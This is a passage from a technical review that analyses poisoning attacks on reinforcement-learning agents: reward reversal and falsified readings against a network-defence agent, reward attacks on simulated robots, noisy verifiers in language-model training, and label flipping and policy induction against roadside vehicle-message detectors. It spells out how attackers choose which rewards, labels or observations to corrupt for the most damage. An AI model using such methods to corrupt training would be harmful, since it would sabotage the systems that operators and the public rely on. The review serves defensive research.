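This shows that the selection rule is rather crude. Suppose one record has a reward of 0.05 and an error of −0.9, and another has a reward of 0.8 and an error of −0.5. The rule picks the first because its error is larger, but reversing its reward adds only 0.19 to the loss, while reversing the second record's reward would add 4.16. Han and colleagues also write that a reversal lowers the loss when $r$ and $e$ have the same sign. That is true only if the error is larger than the reward. If a record has a reward of 0.8 and an error of 0.3, the reversal would add 1.6 to the loss, but the rule excludes the record.

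Choosing rewards this way also requires a lot of access. The attacker has to see the sampled batch and know the agent's parameters to compute the neural network's error on it. An attacker with that much access could probably do more harm in other ways than by reversing a few rewards.

### Slower learning, but the right actions in the end

The attack raised the double DQN's cumulative loss, as intended, but the agent still learned the best actions after a delay. Han and colleagues write that this delay "can be significant" but give no figure. Their graph for this attack plots the loss, not the number of nodes saved, so it doesn't show how badly the agent defended the network in the meantime. That matters for a system that keeps learning while in use, because it defends the network less well until the delay ends.

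It isn't surprising that the agent recovered. If an attacker reverses a random fraction $p$ of the rewards for some action, their average shrinks to

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(-r) = (1-2p)\,r$$

Reversing 5% of rewards at random leaves every average reward at 90% of its original size, so good actions still look better than bad ones. An attacker who chooses which rewards to reverse can do more damage by concentrating on one state and action until more than half of its rewards are false. But the rule used here selects surprising rewards wherever they occur, which may raise the training loss without producing a bad policy.

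The agent's replay memory could have made the attack stronger. The agent used prioritised replay, which draws records with large errors more often, and reversing a reward makes the error larger. If the false reward stays in memory, the agent should train on it more often than on an ordinary record. The printed algorithm alters the sampled batch but doesn't specify whether the stored copy changes too.

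### Two false readings at a time

Because reversing rewards only delayed learning, Han and colleagues designed a second attacker that falsifies the agent's readings of the network. After each step, it changes the reported status of two nodes in the next state, making one clean node appear compromised (a false positive) and one compromised node appear clean (a false negative). The readings are binary, so the attacker needs no gradient. It tries each node in turn and keeps the false positive and the false negative that most reduce the value of the action the agent currently ranks highest. Against A3C, it reduces that action's probability instead.

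When the attacker had full access to the model and a free choice of nodes, the double DQN preserved an average of 3.3 nodes instead of 21, and the A3C agent 4.9 instead of 20. Han and colleagues then restricted the attacker to two possible false positives and two possible false negatives. This weakened the attack, mostly through the limit on false negatives, but the agents still saved fewer than half as many nodes as without poisoning. Using a replica instead of the victim's own network made only a slight further difference, even when the replica was a double DQN and the victim an A3C agent or the reverse. Foley and colleagues, in contrast, later reported that transfer failed. It may have worked here because the task is much smaller and the attacker only has to keep the agent from taking the right action.

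Han and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the sequence of actions the agent would eventually learn and tries to keep the agent from following it. This worked even better, especially against the double DQN. Steering the agent towards a particular wrong action worked less well than keeping it away from the right one. The successful attack therefore closely resembles policy induction, but it has no target policy π_adv, and the results don't show that an attacker could have taught the agent a policy the attacker chose.

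Han and colleagues also do not specify whether the false readings had stopped when they counted the surviving nodes. If the false readings continued, some of the damage could have come from misleading the agent at that moment rather than from what it had learned. The same doubt applies to the Pong result.

A detail in the 2019 follow-up suggests that which readings are wrong matters far more than how many. Han and colleagues write that the detection system's accuracy has no obvious effect on the agent as long as the system catches at least about 75% of compromises, so the agent can apparently tolerate many accidental misses. But two misreadings per step were enough to ruin its performance when they were chosen to hide the best action.

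The 2018 paper proposes a defence that slightly falsifies the rewards. Whenever an action that the agent hadn't chosen at random earns a positive reward, the defender raises that reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. In preliminary tests, this made the double DQN much less vulnerable to false readings, but it did not work well on the 100-node network of the follow-up. There the group instead had the defender look for the changes to the readings that would most raise the value of the best action, on the theory that these undo the attacker's changes. They report that this reduced the damage and did little harm when there was no attack.

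### Why the budgets don't match

| | Reversed rewards | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| Records altered | At most 5% | Every record in the main tests |
| Change to each | Sign of the reward | Status of two nodes out of 32 |
| Aim | Raise the training loss | Make the best next action look worse |
| Access | Training batches and the agent's parameters | Readings, plus the agent's network or a replica |
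| Reported effect | Delay | 21 nodes down to 3.3, or 20 down to 4.9 |

The false-reading attack altered at least twenty times as many records as the reward-reversal attack. There is no obvious way to equate one reversed reward with two false readings, so even altering equal shares of records would not make the budgets equal. Han and colleagues also tested an attacker who falsifies readings only in the first three steps of each episode, and the attack still worked, though less well. But the agents' best responses consist of four isolations, so the first three steps cover most of the important decisions.

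In the 2019 paper, the group says it tried several attacks, including tampering with about 5% of rewards, random changes to the readings and two kinds of chosen changes. It reports that making the best action less likely was the most effective, but doesn't publish those preliminary experiments. The two papers support the conclusion that these reward reversals did less harm than these false readings. They don't show that rewards are a weaker target in general.

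### Reversal without selection in simulated robots

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tested a cruder kind of reversal. The attacker reverses every reward until it reaches its limit of 1% of the training steps, or 6,000 out of 600,000. The agents learn to control two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, using the deep learning algorithms TD3, SAC and DDPG. The table shows the reward of the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for an attacker that adds a fixed amount to the reward, or subtracts it, at random moments.

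| Task and algorithm | No attack | Rewards reversed | Fixed change at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,502 | 3,157 | 3,482 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,496 | 3,521 | 3,355 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 9,341 | 7,463 | 6,622 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,610 | 7,603 | 7,694 |

Reversal reduced the HalfCheetah agents' reward by about a fifth and had little effect on the Hopper agents. This fits with the delay Han and colleagues found, but it is a weak test. An attacker who reverses everything from the start presumably uses up the whole budget early, when the agent knows little, and the agent then has the other 99% of training to recover.

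The same experiments show that an attack can do much more damage when the attacker selects which rewards to change. In an attack that Xu and colleagues call action evasion, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent's action is close to the one an arbitrary policy would choose. The agent learns to avoid those actions, so the attacker soon has few rewards left to change. With the same 1% budget, this attack reduced the TD3 agent's score on Hopper to 159, compared with 3,482 when changes of the same size were made at random moments.

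The size of the false rewards matters too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, reversed the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by a factor δ. An agent trained with TRPO on the Humanoid robot learned about as well as usual when δ was 1, 2 or 4. With δ = 64, TRPO failed completely on every task. With δ = 100, HalfCheetah learned to run backwards. A simple average roughly accounts for this last result. If a fraction ε of the rewards becomes −δr, the average is

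$$r\,[1 - \varepsilon(1+\delta)]$$

With ε = 0.01, the bracket is 0.98 at δ = 1 and turns negative once δ exceeds 99. At δ = 64 it is still 0.35, so the failure there must have another cause, probably the noise that such large rewards add to each update.

Xu and colleagues cite this attack as one that others wrongly believed to be effective. But they tested it without the multiplier, and Zhang and colleagues had also found that form mostly harmless on Humanoid. The two results agree that plain reversal of a small share of rewards does limited damage, and Han and colleagues tested only plain reversal.

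At higher reversal rates, the average reward can understate the damage. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, studied an agent that uses a table instead of a neural network and earns a reward only when it reaches a goal in a grid. After it had learned a route, they reversed its rewards at random. Reversing 30% of rewards did serious damage, and above 40% the agent lost its policy altogether, although the average reward for reaching a goal was still positive. They attribute this to runs of consecutive reversals. A few in a row make the goal look bad to the agent, so it avoids the goal and rarely collects the true rewards that would correct the mistake.

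### Tests on language models in 2026

The most recent evidence on random reversal comes from language models trained to write code. A model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic verifier scores each one by running tests, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, inverted all the test results for a group of attempts with probability $p$, which reverses the direction of that group's update. The expected learning signal then shrinks by the same factor of $1-2p$ as above. They trained Qwen3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems and scored it with uninverted test results. Late in training, the model trained without reversals averaged 0.890. Models trained with 5% to 20% reversals came within one percentage point of that, and at 30% the loss was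 two points. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. With three to six runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than these gaps, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask directly whether false rewards slow learning or change where it ends up. In their mathematical model, the answer depends on

$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

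where $\delta_{FN}$ is the share of correct answers the verifier rejects and $\delta_{FP}$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If $J$ is positive, the model eventually learns to answer correctly. If it is negative, the model gets steadily worse. Experiments with a smaller language model learning Python showed the switch at about the predicted point. When both error rates equal $p$, $J$ is again $1-2p$.

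This supports the idea that reversals at 5% only cause delay, but the delay may be long. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers in this model eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the share falls only as $1/t$. On those approximations, random reversals at 5% would make training take about 1.2 times as long to reach one wrong answer in 100, and about 12 times as long to reach one in 10,000. The network defender learns by a different method, so these numbers don't apply to it, but an agent that has to be very reliable could need much more training.

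All of these reversals are accidental, but an attacker can choose when to reverse the reward. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which concerns a learner that controls a wireless network, describes an attacker who reverses or shrinks the reward only when the agent is doing well. Unlike the loss-based rule of Han and colleagues, this attack consistently punishes good behaviour.

Errors may also do more harm when they persist. Plesner and colleagues picked new rewards to reverse each time a problem came up, so later passes tended to correct earlier mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics data with incorrect annotations and found that accuracy fell consistently as the share of incorrect annotations rose. With half the annotations wrong, several training methods designed for noisy data still did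 3.1% to 7.3% worse than ordinary training on clean data. The two studies also differ in subject and type of error, so persistence may not fully explain their different results. But a label that an attacker has flipped in a stored dataset is wrong on every pass, so later passes don't offset the error.

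## Both attacks on roadside units that detect false vehicle messages

Han and colleagues tampered with an agent that learned alone. Sedar and colleagues tried label flipping and policy induction on roadside units that pass their experience on to another unit. Their study appears to be the only direct comparison of the two attacks in a collaborative system. In all three of their scenarios, policy induction reduced the poisoned unit's reward more than label flipping did. However, they report the damage to the poisoned units only as curves of average reward, without error counts, so it is much less clear which mistakes the units learned to make.

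### How the detector reads a stream of messages

The two parts of the unit's state, recent messages and its own earlier decisions, are both sequences:

$$s^{time} = \langle X_t, \dots, X_{t+n} \rangle, \qquad s^{action} = \langle a_{t-1}, \dots, a_{t+n-1} \rangle$$

Each $X$ is the list of numbers in one message. The unit is presumably about to judge the last message in the window, $X_{t+n}$, since the state already contains its decisions about the earlier ones.

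Reading messages in sequence helps because many false values are plausible individually. For example, a vehicle might report being at one junction and, a second later, at another a kilometre away, which is too far to travel in that time. The detector processes the sequence with an LSTM layer, a neural network layer that carries information forward from earlier messages. Another layer then estimates the long-run reward of flagging the message and of accepting it.

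Sedar and colleagues don't give the values of the four rewards, which are $+a$ for a caught attack, $+b$ for an accepted genuine message, $-c$ for a false alarm and $-d$ for a missed attack. In an earlier short paper on a simpler version of the detector, *Reinforcement Learning-based Misbehaviour Detection in V2X Scenarios*, Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues set $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to 5, 1, 1 and 5. With those values, missing an attack instead of catching it lowers the unit's reward by 10, while raising a false alarm instead of accepting a genuine message lowers it by 2. One missed attack therefore lowers the reward as much as five false alarms. The calculations below use these values, although the roadside study may have used others.

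### Simulated traffic with known answers

The messages come from the extended version of VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated traffic in which some vehicles send false data. In the roadside study, 30% of the vehicles misbehave. The simulation includes each vehicle's true position and motion, so Sedar and colleagues could label each message by comparing its values with the true ones.

A real roadside unit has no such record to check against, which weakens one argument for using reinforcement learning here. In *Enablers for intelligent security enforcement in V2X systems*, a project report that restates the study, Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues (2025) write that supervised learning may be impractical partly because labelled examples are scarce. But their detector also needs a correct label for every message it trains on, because the label determines the reward.

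The share of misbehaving vehicles is also very high. In the earlier paper, Sedar and colleagues call a share this high "rather unlikely in real-world scenarios". It provides many examples of misbehaviour for training, but it also affects which kind of error an unreliable detector tends to make.

That earlier paper also gives some idea of how often such a detector errs without poisoning. The misbehaviour it studied was a sudden stop, in which a vehicle behaves normally for a while and then repeatedly reports a fixed position and zero speed. The group trained separate models on position and on speed, using 2,368 malicious messages from dense traffic, and tested them on sparser traffic that included 1,846 malicious messages.

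| Test sample | Position: precision | Position: recall | Speed: precision | Speed: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 73.5% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 85.6% | 80.2% | 64.2% | 53.6% |

These are only the samples on which the detector did best. Even so, the speed model missed 46% of the malicious messages in the third sample, and more than a third of the messages it flagged were genuine. The group attributes many of the errors to genuine vehicles that had stopped or were moving slowly, which closely resemble attackers pretending to have stopped. The detector in the roadside study uses several features at once and has to detect other kinds of misbehaviour, so these percentages don't apply to it. But they show that an unpoisoned detector can make many errors, and the damage from poisoning has to be measured against that baseline.

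### Two genuine sources and one poisoned source

The roadside experiments use four units. Two genuine sources and one poisoned source train on their own traffic, and the receiving unit later learns from all three. Each experiment applies only one attack to the poisoned source, so none tests an insider and an outsider attacking together.

Sedar and colleagues repeated this arrangement in three scenarios, each designed around something the receiving unit might need from the others.

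| Scenario | What the receiving unit needs to detect | What the sources train on |
|---|---|---|
| Same misbehaviour later | An attack that other units met earlier on the vehicle's route | Random positions, or true positions with a random offset |
| Unfamiliar misbehaviour | An attack it has never seen but that resembles attacks the sources know | Combinations of denial-of-service attacks |
| Partly visible misbehaviour | Attacks that each source can only partly observe | Different message features at each source |

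In a denial-of-service attack, a vehicle floods the channel with messages. Some combinations in the second scenario include random data, and some include Sybil attacks, in which one vehicle pretends to be many. The third scenario represents roadside units that differ in computing power, so some can't process every feature.

### Relabelling one misbehaving vehicle in twenty

The insider's attack is simple:

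1. Pick 5% of the misbehaving vehicles at random.
2. Find all the malicious messages from those vehicles in the source unit's training data.
3. Change their labels from 1 (malicious) to 0 (genuine).

If every vehicle sends messages at the same rate and misbehaving vehicles send only false ones, the attacker relabels 5% of 30%, or 1.5% of all messages. In the denial-of-service scenario, the share could be quite different, because vehicles that flood the channel send far more messages than other vehicles.

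This is a mild attack on a detector with these rewards. Two vehicles that both report random positions look much the same, so suppose the unit can't tell the relabelled ones from the others. When it flags such a message, its average reward is

$$0.95 \times 5 - 0.05 \times 1 = 4.7$$

and when it accepts one, the average is −4.7. Without the attack, the figures would be 5 and −5. Flagging is still much the better choice, so the unit should eventually learn to do it, just as Han and colleagues' network defender learned the right actions after an attacker reversed up to 5% of its rewards.

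The attack could be more harmful than this suggests, because false labels add noise to the training targets, which may slow learning enough to matter within 500 episodes. The attacker also flips labels for whole vehicles, so the unit could learn something peculiar to those vehicles, such as the stretch of road they drove along.

### Altering what the unit sees at every step

In policy induction, an outside attacker first trains a policy π_adv on the reversed reward, which gives $+d$ for missing an attack and $+c$ for a false alarm, and subtracts $a$ or $b$ for a correct decision. The optimal policy under this reward accepts every malicious message and flags every genuine one. Sedar and colleagues' definition allows π_adv to be any policy, including one that lets through a single kind of attack and is otherwise accurate. Such a policy would be harder to notice, but their experiments used the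 one trained on the reversed reward.

The attacker then alters the state at every training step, using a replica of the victim as in the Pong attack. Sedar and colleagues compute the changes with the fast gradient sign method, whereas Behzadan and Munir used the slower saliency-map technique for their full attack. Their printed algorithm also avoids two apparent mistakes in the 2017 version. Sedar and colleagues include the discount factor in the replica's training target and apply the crafted change to the next state only once.

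The attacker needs more than "outsider" implies. Training π_adv on reversed rewards requires knowing which messages are malicious, so the attacker needs labelled traffic similar to the victim's. A public dataset like VeReMi might be enough. Getting the altered values into the detector is harder. Vehicles have already passed authentication in this setting, and the cryptography that protects their messages normally reveals any change made in transit. The attacker would therefore probably have to alter the values after the unit verifies the message but before the detector reads it, which requires some access to the unit's software.

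The state poses a similar problem. As printed, the attack adds its change to the whole state, including the unit's record of its own decisions. An attacker who can alter only incoming messages couldn't change that record. Restricting the attack to the message features would make it more realistic and presumably a little weaker.

### How false observations affect this learner

In Pong, the attack could work through the bootstrapped value because most steps had no reward at all. The roadside unit receives a reward after every message. For a malicious message, its two training targets are

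$$y_{flag} = a + \gamma V(s'_{t+1}), \qquad y_{accept} = -d + \gamma V(s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is the altered next state and $V$ is the target network's highest estimate there. The unit's decision barely affects the next state, so the second terms nearly cancel. Flagging remains ahead by about $a + d$, however much the attacker distorts $V$.

The false next state can still make the targets noisier, but it has little direct influence over which of the two actions the unit chooses. Most of the damage therefore probably comes one step later, when the altered state becomes the current state. The unit then bases its decision and its learning on the altered message, while the reward still depends on the true label. If the changes make malicious and genuine messages look alike to the network, it receives opposite rewards for seemingly identical inputs and can't learn to tell them apart.

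If the changes are too small or too regular, the unit may learn to recognise altered messages. Goodfellow and colleagues used training on crafted examples as a defence, and an attacker who alters every training state in a sense gives the unit the same training. The attacker can counter this by keeping the replica up to date so that the changes target the unit's current weaknesses. The outcome is difficult to predict without an experiment because it depends on the size of the changes and how closely the replica matches the unit.

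### The poisoned units earned less reward

Sedar and colleagues plotted the average reward of the source units over 500 training episodes. The genuine sources had the highest reward in all three scenarios. The unit under label flipping had a lower reward, and the unit under policy induction had the lowest.

The order is the same in all three scenarios, which is encouraging because the kinds of misbehaviour differ and, in the third, so do the features available to each source. But all three scenarios use the same dataset, detector design and two attackers, so they provide little evidence about whether the order would hold with more relabelled vehicles or smaller changes to the messages.

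The study also doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. The policy inducer interferes at every training step, while the label flipper tampers with only a few vehicles' messages, so the attacks differ in both the amount and the kind of tampering. Further experiments could separate these factors by relabeling a much larger share of vehicles or by letting the policy inducer alter only a small share of states. Adding random noise of the same size as the crafted changes would test whether the crafting matters.

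As in Pong, the reward under policy induction was measured while the attacker was still altering what the learner saw, so some of the drop in reward might have disappeared once the attack stopped. Label flipping does not alter the messages, so any errors it causes come from what the unit has learned. The same drop would therefore be stronger evidence of lasting damage under label flipping than under policy induction.

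There is also no curve for the poisoned unit's own traffic without an attack. In the graphs for the first two scenarios, which the 2025 project report reprints, the four curves show two genuine sources and the malicious source under each attack. Each unit receives its own traffic, and some traffic may be harder to judge. The two genuine sources give a rough idea of how much unattacked units differ, but two are too few to tell whether the poisoned unit would have performed as well without an attack.

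### Rewards scored with false labels

Under label flipping, if the curve for the relabelled source shows the reward it received during training, some of that reward is false. In an example with 1,000 messages, 300 of them malicious, the attacker relabels 15. The table gives the average reward per message for two detectors that make no other errors.

| | Scored with true labels | Scored with flipped labels |
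|---|---|---|
| Flags all 300 malicious messages | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| Accepts the 15 relabelled messages | 2.05 | 2.14 |

The detector that resisted the attack earns slightly less reward under the flipped labels than the one that learned them. Both earn less than the 2.20 that a perfect detector earns with clean data. The reward curve could therefore drop slightly even if the attack had done no harm.

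This distortion is probably too small to explain why policy induction came out worse. In this example it is at most 0.09 per message, whereas a unit that had fully learned π_adv would average −2.20. The calculation also bounds the direct harm from label flipping. If the unit misjudges only the messages whose labels changed, its true average falls by 0.15. A larger drop that isn't due to slow learning means the unit also misjudges messages whose labels weren't changed. Readers could make this comparison for the published curves if they had the actual reward values.

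### Had the victim learned the attacker's policy?

In Pong, the reward couldn't show whether the agent had learned the attacker's policy or simply learned nothing. The roadside detector offers a better test. Here are the averages for several simple policies when 30% of messages are malicious:

| Policy | Average reward per message |
|---|---|
| Always right | 2.2 |
| Flag everything | 0.8 |
| Choose at random | 0 |
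| Accept everything | −0.8 |
| Always wrong (the ideal π_adv) | −2.2 |

A unit that ended up well below −0.8 would be doing worse than any unit that ignored the messages and always gave the same answer. It would have to be using the messages to choose wrong answers, which would be good evidence that it had learned something like π_adv. A unit that ended up near zero might only be confused.

This test needs the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the earlier paper's values don't seem to fit. With those values, the average reward per message could not exceed 5 even if every message were malicious, but the vertical axis of one graph extends to 6. The roadside study probably used larger rewards or averaged them differently. The curves therefore show how the attacks rank, but not whether policy induction achieved its stated aim of teaching the victim a chosen policy.

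### Which errors each attack encourages

The label flipper only changes labels from malicious to genuine, so it tends to make the unit miss more attacks. If anything, false alarms should fall because more of the training data is now labelled genuine. An operator who watches only for false alarms could therefore mistake the poisoned unit for an improved one.

The reversed reward behind policy induction favours both kinds of error, but it favours missed attacks more than false alarms. With rewards of 5, 1, 1 and 5, π_adv earns 10 more for accepting a malicious message than for flagging it, and only 2 more for flagging a genuine message than for accepting it. If the attacker's network can't learn to be wrong about everything, training will favour missed attacks.

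The victim, however, still receives true rewards, and these could push it the other way. Suppose the altered states leave the unit unable to distinguish malicious messages from genuine ones. If a fraction $q$ of messages are malicious, it then earns more by flagging everything than by accepting everything when

$$q > \frac{b+c}{a+b+c+d}$$

With the same four values, the threshold is one sixth, or about 17%. The study's 30% is above that, so a thoroughly confused unit should learn to raise false alarms, even though π_adv itself favors missing attacks. On a real road where perhaps 1% of messages are malicious, an equally confused unit should learn to accept every message. The study's unusually high share of misbehaving vehicles could therefore affect both the amount and the kind of damage policy induction does.

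Average reward doesn't show which of these happened. Out of 100 messages with 30 malicious ones, a unit that misses six attacks and raises no false alarms (80% recall, 0% false-alarm rate) earns an average of 1.6. So does a unit that catches every attack but flags 30 of the 70 genuine messages (100% recall, 43% false-alarm rate). Both would produce the same point on the learning curve, but the first lets dangerous messages through, and operators would probably switch off the second because of its false alarms.

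Sedar and colleagues report no error counts for the source units. The directions of error described here therefore follow from how the attacks and rewards work, and nobody can check them against the curves. Counting missed attacks and false alarms at the end of training, on clean messages with true labels, would resolve most of the open questions about what the poisoned units had learned.

### Resilience in the doctoral thesis, and related work

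The curves seem to conflict with a claim in the first author's doctoral thesis, dated the same month as the roadside study. Sedar (2024) writes in the abstract of *Misbehaviour detection and trustworthy collaboration in vehicular communication networks* that poisoning experiments demonstrate the detector's resilience "even under severe conditions of sophisticated adversarial manipulation". But in the roadside study, both attacks lowered the victim's reward.

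The two findings can be compatible. The claim of resilience concerns an approach that Sedar tailored to withstand adversarial attacks and badly formatted training data, so it may not apply to the standard detectors in the source units. "Resilient" could also mean that a detector still works acceptably after poisoning, even if its unit earns less reward than unpoisoned neighbours. The term is too broad to reassure anyone who needs to know how many attacks the detector would miss. It also isn't a reason to discount the roadside curves, which directly compare the attacked units with genuine ones.

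The 2025 project report doesn't independently support either finding, because it comes from the same group and presents the same experiments. In it, Sedar and colleagues describe the effect of this kind of tampering on misbehaviour detection as "rather unexplored". In *LFD-IDS*, Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli study the related problem of label flipping against a deep-learning system that detects cyberattacks on connected vehicles. Their work supports the view that vehicle security systems are a realistic target for this attack, but it isn't a replication of the roadside comparison.

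Sedar relies partly on resilience, but the thesis also proposes that a receiving unit measure how far it can trust each source before learning from that source's experience. A source whose own detection has become only slightly worse may still harm the receiving unit's learning, particularly if the receiving unit has never seen the kind of misbehaviour that the source has learned to accept.

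## What reached the unit that learned from a poisoned one

The roadside study uses the trust measure from Sedar's thesis to select which sources the receiving unit learns from. Sedar and colleagues compared a unit that learned alone with units that also learned from other sources, sometimes including a poisoned one. Every unit that received experience scored better than the one that learned alone, and a poisoned source made little difference to the final scores. However, the receiving unit always screened its sources and their records, so the study doesn't show how much harm poisoned experience would do without that screening.

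### Trying out each source's policy

Before it accepts any experience, the receiving unit runs each source's policy on its own traffic for a limited number of episodes, $N_e$. It adds up the rewards that policy $\pi_i$ earns:

$$G_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N_e} R_j(\pi_i)$$

Here $R_j$ is the total reward in episode $j$, according to the receiving unit's own reward function. The unit then rescales the totals so that the best source gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

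$$T_i = \frac{G_i - G_{min}}{G_{max} - G_{min}}$$

The result, $T_i$, is the source's trust value. The unit accepts sources whose trust value reaches a threshold, and each accepted source supplies a share of the transferred records in proportion to its trust:

$$\eta_i = \frac{T_i}{\sum_k T_k}$$

The sum covers only the accepted sources. Sedar and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.5, which other trust schemes often treat as neutral, and 0.8.

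Suppose three sources earn totals of 900, 750 and 400, which give them trust values of 1, 0.7 and 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the best source supplies 59% of the transferred records and the middle one supplies 41%. If the threshold rises to 0.8, the best source supplies all of them.

The test judges a source by how well its policy works on the receiving unit's own traffic, so the unit doesn't have to know which attack the source suffered, or whether there was one. But the unit needs correct labels for that traffic, and an attacker who could change them would corrupt the trust values too.

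The test also covers only the misbehaviour that occurs in the receiving unit's traffic. If a source has learned to accept a kind of attack that the receiving unit has never met, the source's policy loses no reward for it during the trial. This gap is serious when the receiving unit wants help with unfamiliar misbehaviour, because it can't test how the source's policy handles it.

Trust values are also purely relative. Three good sources with totals of 1,000, 990 and 985 get trust values of 1, 0.33 and 0, so the unit rejects two of them at either threshold. Three bad sources with totals of −500, −600 and −900 get 1, 0.75 and 0, so two of them pass at 0.5. Requiring a minimum total reward, such as the total the unit can earn with its own policy, would prevent the second mistake.

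### How did a poisoned source pass?

Rescaling gives the worst source a trust value of zero, so that source can't pass either threshold. But Sedar and colleagues report that the poisoned source took part at the 0.5 threshold, while only genuine sources took part at 0.8. With two genuine sources and one poisoned source, this is possible only if a genuine source did worst in the receiving unit's trial.

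The poisoned source failed at 0.8, so under the printed rule it wasn't the best source, and its trust value was between 0.5 and 0.8. The best source was genuine and had a trust value of 1. The "genuine only" transfer therefore used one source, and the mixed transfer used that source plus the poisoned one, which supplied between 33% and 44% of the records.

This doesn't fit the paper's description very well. Sedar and colleagues refer to genuine "sources", plural, at the 0.8 threshold. If both genuine sources had reached 0.8, the poisoned one would have ranked last and scored zero. Ranking the label-flipped and policy-induced sources together with the two genuine ones doesn't solve the problem, because one poisoned source would still score zero, and both took part in transfers at the 0.5 threshold.

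The experiments may have used a different scale from the printed one, or the ranking may have included weaker sources that the paper doesn't describe. The poisoned source may also actually have outperformed a genuine one. The policy-induced source might do reasonably well on the receiving unit's unaltered traffic if much of the damage at the source was temporary. But the poisoned source would have had to beat a genuine source in every test case and under both attacks, which seems unlikely. Sedar and colleagues don't publish the trust values, which would show what happened.

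### What the transferred records contain

In Sedar and colleagues' training algorithm, the receiving unit collects records by following the accepted policies and computes the rewards with its own reward function. Elsewhere, they describe the records as samples from the source units' environments. How much of the poisoning can reach the receiving unit depends on which description is correct.

If the source's policy acts on the receiving unit's traffic, the labels are correct and the messages are unaltered, so only the source's choice of actions can be bad. Suppose a poisoned policy accepts a malicious message and gets a reward of $-d$. The record of this mistake is accurate, and a DQN can learn from it because it doesn't have to imitate the actions in its training data. With only two actions, learning that accepting the message is bad is almost as useful as learning that flagging it is good.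 A source that makes many mistakes could therefore be fairly harmless, as long as its records include enough examples of both actions for the unit to compare them.

If the records instead contain the source's own traffic, they can pass poisoned data to the receiving unit. Recomputing the reward from a flipped label gives the same false reward. A policy inducer's altered messages would also reach the receiving unit, paired with correct rewards.

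### A filter printed in both directions

The receiving unit mixes the transferred records with its own and draws random batches for training. A filter called experience selection then selects which records to use by comparing the unit's current estimate $Q_\theta(s,a)$ with each record's training target, $y$.

Sedar and colleagues define the filter as keeping records with $y > Q_\theta(s,a)$, those that turned out better than the receiving unit estimated. The reasoning comes from lower-bound Q-learning. No policy can earn more on average than the best one, so the return from any policy is a lower bound on the best achievable return. If a source earned more than the unit estimated, the estimate is too low and should go up. A lower return is no reason to reduce the estimate, because the source may have acted badly.

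Earlier methods filter in this direction. The agent in *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) learns from its own past decisions, but only when the return was higher than its estimate. *REPAINT* (2020) applies a similar idea to transfer between tasks. It uses the receiving task's rewards to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent normally expects from that state, and keeps the source's records with a high advantage. The pseudo-code for REPAINT in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (2023) removes every record whose advantage is below a threshold.

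The roadside study's algorithm has the opposite rule. It keeps a record if $Q_\theta(s,a) \ge y$ and removes it otherwise, and the accompanying explanation describes the same rule. Sedar and colleagues print both versions again in the 2025 project report, so it is unclear which one they used in the experiments.

The choice matters a lot when some labels are false. The example below uses one malicious message, the reward values from the group's earlier paper (5, 1, 1 and 5) and a discounted next-state value of 3.6. Partway through training, the receiving unit's value estimates are 6 for flagging and 2 for accepting.

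| Label | Source's action | Target $y$ | Unit's estimate | Kept if $y > Q$ | Kept if $Q \ge y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flag | 8.6 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Correct | Accept | −1.4 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Flipped | Flag | 2.6 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Flipped | Accept | 4.6 | 2 | Yes | No |

Each version of the filter keeps one true record and one false one. The false record is the reward for accepting the message when the filter uses $y > Q$, and the penalty for flagging it when the filter uses $Q \ge y$. Neither version can detect poisoning, because both check only whether a record is better or worse than expected.

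When the labels are correct, the intended version removes the poisoned source's mistakes and keeps its good decisions, while the reversed version does the opposite. Keeping only the mistakes isn't necessarily harmful, since they come with true penalties, but every update then lowers an estimate.

The intended version also has weaker theoretical support than it might seem. The lower bound holds for returns that a policy has earned, and *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (Tang, 2020) extends it to returns measured over several steps. The roadside filter instead uses one real reward plus the unit's own estimate of all later rewards. If that estimate is too high, $y$ may exceed the best achievable return, and the filter will keep the record and raise the estimate further. The guarantee also fails if the reward is false.

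Sedar and colleagues use the filter only early in training, after which the receiving unit returns to ordinary DQN training on its own records. They switch because a source's traffic may differ from the receiving unit's, which could introduce a bias. The switch also protects against poisoning, because it gives the unit time to correct what it learned from a bad source before anyone measures its final performance.

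### Detection scores after transfer

Sedar and colleagues summarise detection with the F-score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows the receiving unit's F-scores for two kinds of misbehaviour in each scenario. An F-score is high only when precision and recall are both high. The first two rows cover misbehaviour that other units had met earlier, the Sybil rows cover unfamiliar misbehaviour, and the last two rows cover attacks that each source could only partly observe. In the columns for poisoned sources, the transfer also included genuine experience.

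| Misbehaviour | With label-flipped source | With policy-induced source | Genuine only | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Position | 0.9879 | 0.9887 | 0.9865 | 0.9166 |
| Random Position Offset | 0.9826 | 0.9862 | 0.9847 | 0.9127 |
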